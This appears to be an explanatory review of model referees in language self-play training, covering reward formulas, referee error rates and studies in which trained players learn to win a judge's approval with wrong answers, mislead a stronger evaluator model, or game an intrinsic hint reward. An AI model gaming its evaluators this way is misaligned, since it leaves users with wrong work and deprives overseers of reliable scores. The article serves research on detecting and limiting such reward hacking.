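# Model Referees in Open-Ended Language Self-Play

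## What a model referee does in language self-play, and when one is needed

In self-play, an AI system trains with opponents, partners or tasks supplied by copies or earlier versions of itself. The method became famous through board games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Go suits self-play because its rules determine the winner.

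Researchers now also train large language models through self-play, where the winner is often harder to determine. For many kinds of text, no rule determines which of two texts is better, so another model has to read and score them. That model is the referee, and the models whose text it scores are the players. Research papers usually call the referee a judge or a reward model, and a player a policy.

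### A game that a program can decide

Some games made of ordinary conversation still need no model referee. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on one called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker receives a hidden word and tries to get a defender to say it, without saying it first. The defender does not know the word and can win by announcing a correct guess, but gets only one guess. In one sample game the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction, and won when the defender replied that it was the ball's momentum.

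A short program decides all this. It lists the forms of the hidden word (the plural, endings such as "-ing" and "-ed"), searches both players' lines for them, and checks any guess. It doesn't consider how appealing the writing is. The attacker's total reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The program can miss related words. In another sample game the word was "vaccine", and the defender said "vaccination" without losing.

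The method, called SPAG, produced a modest gain. Cheng and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate games played by GPT-4, then ran three rounds of self-play over a list of 50,000 words. The model's average score on a set of mostly reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A control model given the same imitation training and then ordinary fine-tuning reached 51.2, so self-play probably accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 points.

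Now suppose that two copies of a model each write an essay urging a city to close its centre to cars, and the more persuasive essay wins. A program can't decide the winner by searching for a particular word. It could count words or check that both essays are in English, but a dull essay would pass both tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and notes that asking which is better is a different sort of question from asking who is president of the United States. When choosing their game, Cheng and colleagues passed over negotiation and bargaining partly because those games need human judgments or a reward model to determine the outcome.

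### The training loop

Whoever or whatever decides the winner, the loop has the same shape:

1. Something poses a task, such as a hidden word, an essay question or a motion for debate.
2. The players produce text.
3. The referee reads the task and the text and returns a score or a verdict.
4. The training code converts scores into rewards, one for each player or each piece of text.
5. An update changes the players' weights so that text like the well-rewarded text becomes more likely.
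6. The updated players begin the next round.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with a model at step 3. They prompted one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both as a "Challenger" that wrote instructions and as a "Solver" that answered each instruction several times. A separate reward model scored every answer. The Solver earned more for answers that beat the average score for their instruction, and the Challenger earned more for instructions with a low average score. So the tasks got harder as the answers got better, with no human-written prompts in the training set.

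| Part of the loop | Adversarial Taboo, Cheng and colleagues | Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Fixed word list | Challenger, which trains along with the Solver |
| Players | One model in two roles; a frozen copy plays each round's games | One model in two roles |
| Referee | A program | A frozen reward model; later also a frozen copy of the starting model |
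| Sum of rewards | Zero | Zero at first, then not |

A frozen component keeps its weights while the rest of the system trains. The players must train for anything to improve, but almost everything else is a choice. The tasks can come from a fixed list or from a model that is also learning. The opponent can be the current model or an old copy. The referee can stay frozen or co-evolve, which means that training alternates between it and the players.

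Kuba and colleagues added the second referee in the right-hand column because the Solver, trained with one reward model, had drifted into answering most instructions in Python code. These answers scored well but were unhelpful. The second referee, a frozen copy of the starting model, graded each exchange against a rubric of seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the instruction was clear and whether the answer covered the core of the instruction.

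On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the final model won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting point, and a model trained conventionally on human-supplied prompts won 40.9%. The baseline is a third rather than a half, because the starting model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. GPT-4o picked the winners, so the result shows that training on one model referee's signal raised the win rate under another, which is weaker evidence than a score against an answer key.

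### How a score changes a model

In **reinforcement learning from a score**, the model writes a response, the response receives a number, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the usual setup for language models, as Lambert describes it, a whole response counts as one action and earns one reward. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model), where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the distance is the KL divergence, and β sets how heavily the distance counts. This penalty slows the model's drift towards strange text that happens to score well, but doesn't stop it.

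Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four essays scoring 8, 6, 6 and 4 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the model moves towards the first and away from the last. If all four score 6, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A referee that gives nearly everything the same score is therefore useless for GRPO, even if the score is accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, also points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

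*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way to train on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The update widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Because the objective depends only on this gap, both probabilities can fall during training. Lambert notes that they often do, with the rejected one falling further. In self-play, the referee can supply the pairs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model generate answers, accept or reject them, and then train on pairs that favoured its accepted answers over its rejected ones.

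In **best-of-N selection**, the model writes N responses and the referee picks the best. No weights change, so this is an easy way to try out a referee before training against it. If the model is then fine-tuned on the winners, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which Lambert says typically uses 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. SPAG borrowed the idea by training each role only on games it had won.

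In a zero-sum game, such as Taboo, one player's gain is the other's loss. An essay contest becomes zero-sum if the preferred essay earns +1 and the other −1. The average reward of two evenly matched copies then stays at zero whether both are getting better, getting worse, or learning to flatter the referee. Kuba and colleagues began with a zero-sum game, but it stopped being zero-sum when they added the rubric score to both players' rewards. They could then continue training more or less indefinitely.

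**Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons.** A referee can score each text alone, say 7 out of 10, or read two and name the better. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) makes the same distinction between methods that assign a value to each output and methods that observe only comparisons. Under a widely used comparison prompt, which Lambert reprints, the referee answers A, B or tie and is instructed to disregard the order and length of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model links the two forms by making the probability that one text beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. With comparisons, the referee doesn't have to apply the same scale consistently across thousands of essays, but it has to make more judgments. Eight essays need eight absolute scores but 28 comparisons to cover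 every pair.

### Counting a referee's errors

Suppose a referee accepts or rejects 100 answers that someone who knows the truth has already sorted into good and bad. The figures are invented.

| | Referee accepts | Referee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Bad answers | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The referee accepts 36 of the 40 good answers, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 18 of the 60 bad answers, a false-positive rate of 30%. The training score would therefore show 54% of answers succeeding, although only 40% are good.

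Suppose the players then find a style of bad answer that the referee tends to accept, and the false-positive rate climbs to 80%. The referee now accepts 48 bad answers along with the same 36 good ones, so the score rises from 54% to 84% even though the answers have not improved. Zhou measured this pattern on school mathematics with a reference-free referee, which is given the task and the answer but no correct solution.

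*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a referee that makes random mistakes. In this analysis, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is J/σ, where J is the referee's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, good answers become more common, though more slowly the smaller J is. If J is zero, the language model drifts, and if J is below zero, training makes it worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code showed the same switch at J = 0. In the invented example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after the players find their trick.

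That is reassuring only if the mistakes are random. A model referee's mistakes tend to follow features of the text, such as a confident opening, and players can learn to produce those features. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an arithmetic checker and found that training could collapse completely even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start. A referee needs a good J on a test set collected before training, but that score is weak evidence of how accurate the referee will be at step 500.

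All of this also depends on how answers are sorted into good and bad. An answer key can sort arithmetic answers, but people have to sort persuasive essays, and they will disagree. For essays, the two rates therefore describe agreement with a particular set of raters. The table's calculations still apply to writing, but the percentages measured in mathematics don't, and they shouldn't be quoted as an essay referee's error rate.

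### The first decision: is there a rule?

Anyone setting up self-play should first look for a check that does not depend on a model's opinion: a rule of the game, an answer key, or an executor, which runs code and observes the result. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50, compared with about 0.90 for the rule-based checker. The type of error also matters, because rejecting a correct answer wastes it, while accepting a wrong one trains the model on it.

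Rules fail too, mostly where they test something narrower than what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and usually differed from the expected answer in notation, formatting or language. Software tests can also accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. When rules are too strict, a sensible compromise is to call a model only after the rule rejects an answer. One such system, TinyV, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%, but its developers did not report how often the model accepted wrong answers.

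If no rule can judge performance on a task, it may be possible to replace the task with a game whose outcome a rule can decide. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does this with SpyRL, which turns open-ended tasks into a game of hidden information. Winning the game has to require skill at the original task, which is hard to arrange for persuasion or literary quality. Tasks that can't be replaced this way need a model referee. Even then, a program can enforce the word limit and the format, which leaves fewer judgments for the referee to get wrong.

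Many tasks have no verifiable answers, and researchers have studied self-play on them much less. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies by task domain and found them concentrated where answers are verifiable, chiefly in mathematics and code. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026) likewise describes earlier self-play as almost exclusively about verifiable reasoning, and lists summarising, storytelling and open-ended question answering among the uses left out. Researchers have begun to work on such tasks, and *SCOPE* (2026), in which the model grades its own work against a rubric, claims to be the first self-play method for open-ended tasks that needs no outside data. That claim is debatable, since Kuba and colleagues had, the year before, trained a model on instructions it wrote itself, though with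 a ready-made reward model as referee.

The imbalance exists because an answer key lets researchers catch a referee's mistakes, so they have measured referees best on the tasks where a referee is least needed. That work gives someone training a model to argue or write some confidence that players will learn to produce whatever the referee accepts, and that the referee's errors will change as the players do. Researchers have mostly not yet measured how fast this happens with essays or how far it goes.

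## How players learn to exploit a model referee

A reference-free referee has no correct solution to compare an answer against. It could solve the problem itself, but it mostly judges how plausible the answer looks, based on whether the steps seem to follow, whether the numbers come from the question, and whether the conclusion is clear. This is somewhat useful because correct answers usually look plausible, but some wrong answers do too, and the referee accepts them.

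When the referee accepts some wrong answers and rejects others, training makes the accepted kind more common in the next round. This can happen without the player having any plan to cheat or any information that a referee exists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to evaluators compressing many qualities into one score, so that a sound argument and a fabricated one can score the same and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

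### Self-play checked against a hidden answer key

The most direct measurement comes from Zhou, who trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, one 4-billion-parameter model was both player and referee. In each round it answered 128 questions four times each, then graded every answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as acceptance. For grading, Zhou gave it separate instructions to be strict, solve the problem independently and distrust any instructions inside an answer. Zhou then updated the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. Each run lasted two rounds, and Zhou used three random seeds.

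Zhou also switched off the player's thinking mode and required it to return a final answer and a trace of its working. This kept accuracy near 20% on a kind of problem that the model mostly solves when it can reason at length. Zhou did this to imitate a player at the limit of its ability while keeping a task whose answers a program can check.

The check was a hidden anchor, a program that compared each final number with the answer key for 1,319 test questions. Its results were never included in a prompt or used in a reward, so neither player nor referee saw them.

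During self-play, the referee's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The referee–truth gap, acceptance minus accuracy, grew from 0.507 to 0.735. The referee was already poor before training, so self-play added about 0.23 to the gap.

When one model is both player and referee, a higher acceptance rate could just mean that training has made it a more lenient grader. To test this, Zhou froze the original model and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. The later wrong answers that passed were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

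The referee's initial error rates may explain how this happened. Before training, the referee accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by almost four to one, so about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong, as were about 97% of those it rejected. Most training pairs therefore probably contained two wrong answers, and from these the player would have learned which kind of wrong answer the referee accepts.

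A control run kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the matching run with the referee's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. So DPO alone does not inflate the score. The flat accuracy is also less surprising given the control, because this player improved little in so short a run even with a perfect reward.

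More rounds did not help. Over five rounds, again with three seeds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy changed by 0.024, which is within the variation between seeds.

Zhou then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, in both roles. In three of five seeds, acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Neither rose in the other two seeds. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that a set-up is safe. In the three affected seeds, Gemma's answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's answers had not grown longer, so monitoring length alone would have missed the problem in Qwen.

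Players also learn to exploit a referee when they can write out their reasoning, so suppressed reasoning is probably not the whole cause. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let the players write out their working and trained them with GRPO against separate frozen referees. The players were small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, tested in 12 pairings with different referees. Acceptance of answers to held-out questions rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the 12. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. In the worst, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy fell to 0.02. Rewarding players from the answer key instead raised the larger player's accuracy by 0.054 but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one.

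The wrong answers that passed were mostly ordinary mistakes, which a filter for strange text would not have caught. In one, the player correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In a sample of 220 such answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip.

### The size of the gap and its ceiling

A short formula links the gap to the referee's errors. Let a be the player's accuracy, F the false-positive rate and M the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the referee rejects. The referee accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

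acceptance = a × (1 − M) + (1 − a) × F

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × M

The first term measures the wrong answers that the referee accepts, and the second measures the right answers that it rejects. After training, the first of Zhou's three seeds had an accuracy of about 0.20, a false-positive rate of 0.906 and a true-positive rate of about 0.965, so M was about 0.035. The gap was then 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The mean gap over the three seeds was 0.735.

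In that seed, the true-positive rate had barely changed from its starting value, while the false-positive rate had risen from 0.651. The difference between the two rates, J, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. By the end, the referee's verdict carried almost no information about whether an answer was right. The referee still accepted nearly every right answer, so testing it on right answers alone would not have revealed the problem.

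Since F cannot exceed 1 and M cannot fall below 0, the gap can never be larger than 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. A player that is usually right has few wrong answers for the referee to accept. Zhou's results show how much this matters:

| Player and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
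| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The gap in the third row is small because the player gives few wrong answers, even though the referee accepts more than half of them. A small gap can come from either a good player or a good referee, and it may widen when the questions get harder. On TruthfulQA, the gap is negative because the referee wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

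This is awkward for anyone planning self-play, because a player most needs to improve on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes. The ceiling also applies to essays if a is the share of essays that a chosen group of readers would accept.

Zhou also proposes a risk score, which multiplies the referee's false-positive rate by the player's error rate, both measured before training. This product is the first term of the gap formula. Consistent with the score, Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers strictly (a starting false-positive rate of 0.13), showed weaker inflation than Qwen3-4B (0.65).

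The risk score is a rough forecast. For the Qwen3 players with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Zhou's figures give risk scores of about 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.35, and the gaps after training were 0.64, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.53. The 8-billion-parameter player has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap, because its referee was strict at first and became lenient during training, with its false-positive rate rising from 0.44 to 0.93. Wang compared the score with the eventual depth of exploitation in eight pairings and found a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The starting false-positive rate alone had a correlation of 0.71. Eight pairings are too few to settle much, but they favour counting the player's mistakes as well as the referee's.

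### Selection alone has the same effect

A referee's blind spots can inflate a score even when no weights change. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judge them without running them. Unit tests hidden from the model determined which programs were correct. With one program per problem, the referee's acceptance rate was 0.20 above the share that passed the tests. When the referee picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

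Suppose that every program a player writes for a problem fails, and that the referee wrongly accepts 30% of failing programs, with independent mistakes. If the player writes 16 programs, the referee will accept at least one 99.7% of the time, and selection will pick an accepted program even though it fails. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that the player writes a good one, but also that the referee accepts a bad one.

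The player could reason freely in this experiment, so the result does not depend on the handicap in the GSM8K runs. Results were similar on 30 competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, where Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers and reached a gap of 0.348, though about a third of its answers had no readable final result.

Researchers can try this on an essay referee by having people rate the essays it picks at N = 1 and at N = 16. If the referee's score rises but the human ratings don't, training against that referee will probably also raise its score without raising the human ratings.

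### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers had measured a related effect before model referees became common in self-play. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs instead. They used these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a player against the smaller models. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

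Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Both depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised player and the starting one:

- best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the reward model's signal produces, and β how quickly exploitation reduces it. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d = 2 corresponds to an N of about 150. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance (about 2.7 times).

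Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's score were the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, some responses would score high by luck, but picking high scores would still select better responses on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than expected but never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model that has only seen longer answers win may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

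Adding the usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The player reached no higher gold score at a given distance, though this result might depend on the training settings.

The main difference from Zhou's result is that Gao's players improved before they got worse, so stopping at the right moment would have kept a real gain. Zhou's runs produced no gain, and Wang's produced at most a very small one. A designer who expects Gao's older pattern and plans to stop at the peak may not find one.

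The problem persists with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

A more recent law, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), relates the best achievable gain to the amount of data and the KL divergence allowed. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Raising K beyond about log M brings no benefit and risks harm. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the predicted dependence on M fitted the peak scores closely. If the maximum gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going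 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The paper tested selection and reweighting of fixed samples and left the training of players for later work, so the law is a guide to how much data a learned referee needs but not yet a safe training budget.

The reward-model experiments of Gao and of Aouad use a larger model's preferences in place of the truth. They measure how far a player drifts from those preferences, so they don't count mistakes that the larger model shares with the smaller one.

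### Exploitation without an answer key

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model judge's scores with human ratings, starting from 23 college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and wrote feedback. The author then revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people rated each version under the same rubric, without seeing the others.

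With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which dropped in the last round. Grammar was the only area where both people and the judge saw continued improvement. No weights had changed, so the effect must have come from the conversation. A fresh copy of the judge that saw the essay without the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. With GPT-4, the inflation was milder, and human ratings were rising again by the end. The experiment is small and the models are old, but it supports the easy precaution of showing an essay referee the finished text without its drafting history.

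Exploitation returns strongly when players train on open-ended tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained players with 4 to 8 billion parameters to follow general instructions. The referees were Qwen3 models trained to imitate the scores of a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every player trained against a referee that scored without first reasoning ended up severely exploiting it. Most earned the highest possible score from their own referee while their score from the stronger model fell, and larger referees only delayed this.

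Players trained against referees that reasoned first, and that had learned from the stronger model's reasoning, seemed not to exploit them, since the stronger model also scored these players highly. But Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these players and found that it had learned to mislead the stronger model as well. That player, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also beat a Gemini baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge. On a task with no answer key, a second, stronger model is therefore a poor substitute for a hidden anchor, because a player can fool a model it never trained against.

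In mathematics, Zhou likewise found that larger referees and panels of different models still accepted most of the wrong answers that self-play had produced. Making the referee commit to its own answer first did stop the false positives, but this requires a task where two answers can be matched.

### Predicting the first exploit

A referee may have many known weaknesses, and patching all of them takes a lot of work. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which one a player will exploit first. They studied 14 known kinds of empty response, which contain no real mathematics but which some referees mark as correct. Before training, they measured how often the player produced each kind and how often the referee accepted it. The product of these two rates is that kind's exposure.

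Training can only reinforce what the player already writes and the referee already rewards. In a training step with 256 responses, a pattern that the player produces 1% of the time and the referee accepts 80% of the time earns about two rewards. A second pattern that the referee accepts 95% of the time, but that the player produces only 0.2% of the time, earns about one reward every two steps. The first pattern should become common sooner, even though the second would look more dangerous in a test of the referee alone.

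Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO 36 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter player and seven referees. Exploitation appeared in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone predicted that pattern in 6 of the runs, and the player's habits alone predicted it in 2. Patterns became much more common after earning a few hundred rewards, so exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In ten runs, predictions were recorded in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in nine of them, and all nine exploits began within the predicted window.

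Exploitation appeared only on hard questions. On a hard question the referee accepts few of the responses in a GRPO group, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy questions. This fits the ceiling in Zhou's formula, where exploitation also requires a player that often fails. Zhou's risk score multiplies how often the player is wrong by how often the referee accepts a wrong answer, so it measures exposure to all wrong answers together.

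Exposure measured on the starting player predicts only the first exploit. In several runs a different pattern later took over, usually one with low exposure at the start. Once the first exploit appears throughout the group, its rewards are no longer above average, and only a pattern that the referee accepts even more often can start to replace it.

The conditions were also artificial. Unlike Zhou's referees, these were given the correct answer. The untrained player produced the 14 patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, too rarely for any to become common within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. A larger player might have habits of its own that don't need to be added this way.

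The same audit would suit an essay referee. One could list suspected tricks, such as invented statistics or praise for the reader, count how often the player's essays use them, and add each trick to weak essays to see how often the verdict changes. This would rank the listed tricks but miss any that nobody had thought of. The wrong solutions that passed in Zhou's and Wang's experiments had no distinctive trick to list.

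## Rewards taken from the players' behaviour instead of a verdict

One response to referee exploitation is to compute the reward from the players' own behaviour instead of a model's verdict on the text. The reward can depend on how confident a player is in its answer, for example, or on whether the other players can tell which one lacked information. This saves the cost of running a strong referee, so it is worth considering before choosing one. The risk is that players learn to change the measured behaviour without writing any better.

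### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Researchers call a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without an answer key. A certainty reward is higher when the player assigns high probabilities to the tokens (words and word fragments) it writes. An agreement reward goes to answers that match the majority of the player's attempts at the same question. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates such rewards from those based on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, which someone has to supply.

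He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a majority-vote reward. At first it did as well on three competition benchmarks as a model trained with the answer key. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

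Their explanation is that training moves probability towards whatever answer the model already favours, which helps if that answer is right and entrenches the mistake if it is wrong. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. Some certainty rewards also damaged the text. One led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, and two others led to repetition.

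These experiments covered only mathematics. Majority voting doesn't work for essays, because no two essays will match. Certainty can be calculated for any text, but rewarding it would probably favour predictable prose.

### G-Zero: measuring the effect of a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use a different signal, which is how far a hint shifts a model away from the answer it gave unaided. They train two models, a Proposer and a Generator, in rounds:

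1. The Proposer writes a question and a short hint about how to answer it.
2. The Generator answers the question without the hint.
3. The training code calculates the probability of each token in that answer, first given the question alone and then given the question and the hint. The average fall in log-probability is called Hint-δ, and it is the Proposer's main reward.
4. GRPO updates the Proposer while the Generator stays frozen.
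5. The updated Proposer writes about 2,000 new questions with hints, and the Generator answers each question with and without its hint.
6. After filtering, DPO trains the Generator to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the question.

For an unaided answer of T tokens, the formula is:

δ = (1/T) × Σ [log p(token | question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, hint, earlier tokens)]

Here is an invented answer of three tokens:

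| Token | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 |
| helps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| children | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.223 |

The falls add up to 0.446, so their mean, δ, is about 0.149. It can be smaller in practice. In one published example δ was 0.056, so the hint made each token about 5% less likely on average. Using the mean rather than the sum stops the Proposer from earning more simply by asking questions that need long answers.

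Huang and colleagues argue that δ can be large only if the question is hard and the hint is informative. A hint adds little to an easy question, and an uninformative hint changes nothing. They also expected the Proposer to look for shortcuts, so they subtract two penalties from δ:

- **Length:** a hint loses 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond 200. A 400-character hint loses 0.06, enough to cancel a δ of 0.056.
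- **Duplication:** the code groups questions with similar wording, and each question loses the share of the batch that its group makes up. If a quarter of the questions are near copies, each of them loses 0.25.

The filter in step 6 keeps only the pairs in the lower half of the δ scores, even though the Proposer trains to make δ large. Huang and colleagues reason that pairs with a small shift teach finer distinctions, while a very large shift can destabilise training or indicate that the hint revealed the answer. After one round with Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score across seven benchmarks was 34.96 with the lower half, 34.65 with no filter and 34.04 with the upper half, compared with 33.95 before training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence for the filter is weak.

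The main reported gains are 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 on AIME 25, a competition mathematics test. They come from different models:

| Model, before training → after two rounds | AlpacaEval | AIME 25 | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.94 → 8.47 | 7.19 → 12.40 | 33.95 → 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.12 → 27.86 | 0.42 → 0.63 | 42.77 → 43.90 |

AIME 25 has only 30 problems, so 5.21 points is about one and a half more correct answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran G-Zero as a baseline in *J-Zero*, and the same Qwen model gained 1.87 points.

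The AlpacaEval gain still depends on a referee, because another model, Qwen3-235B, compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picked the better. The Generator never trained against this referee, so it could not learn to exploit it directly. But the hints often call for more structure and a stronger opening, and a model referee may rate these more highly than a human reader would. IFEval avoids this problem by using a program to check whether answers follow instructions. Its four scores rose by an average of 1.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama.

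### Whether a larger shift means a better answer

The formula for δ contains the unaided answer and the hint but not the hinted answer, so it can't measure whether the hinted answer is better. A hint to reply in French would make the opening words of an English answer very unlikely and so raise δ, even if the reader wanted English. The Proposer is instructed to write hints that improve the response, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

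One of the published examples shows how hard the difference can be to judge. The task is to write a concise email persuading a busy, business-minded reader to fund school art programmes. The hint is to open with an anecdote or statistic and present the money as an investment. The hinted email does both and is livelier than the unaided one. It is also longer, and it says that students who take part in the arts are four times more likely to be recognised for academic achievement. This email counts as the better one in training, although the statistic is not checked. If many hints call for striking figures, the Generator could learn to invent them.

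The Proposer also seems to have learned to exploit δ. In a trial third round with Llama, the Generator's answers became so short that the filters rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the Proposer finding odd hints that changed the probabilities a lot but gave no useful guidance. Their version of DPO, which averages over tokens, made the shortening worse. Reward hacking therefore still occurred without a referee, and they report only two rounds.

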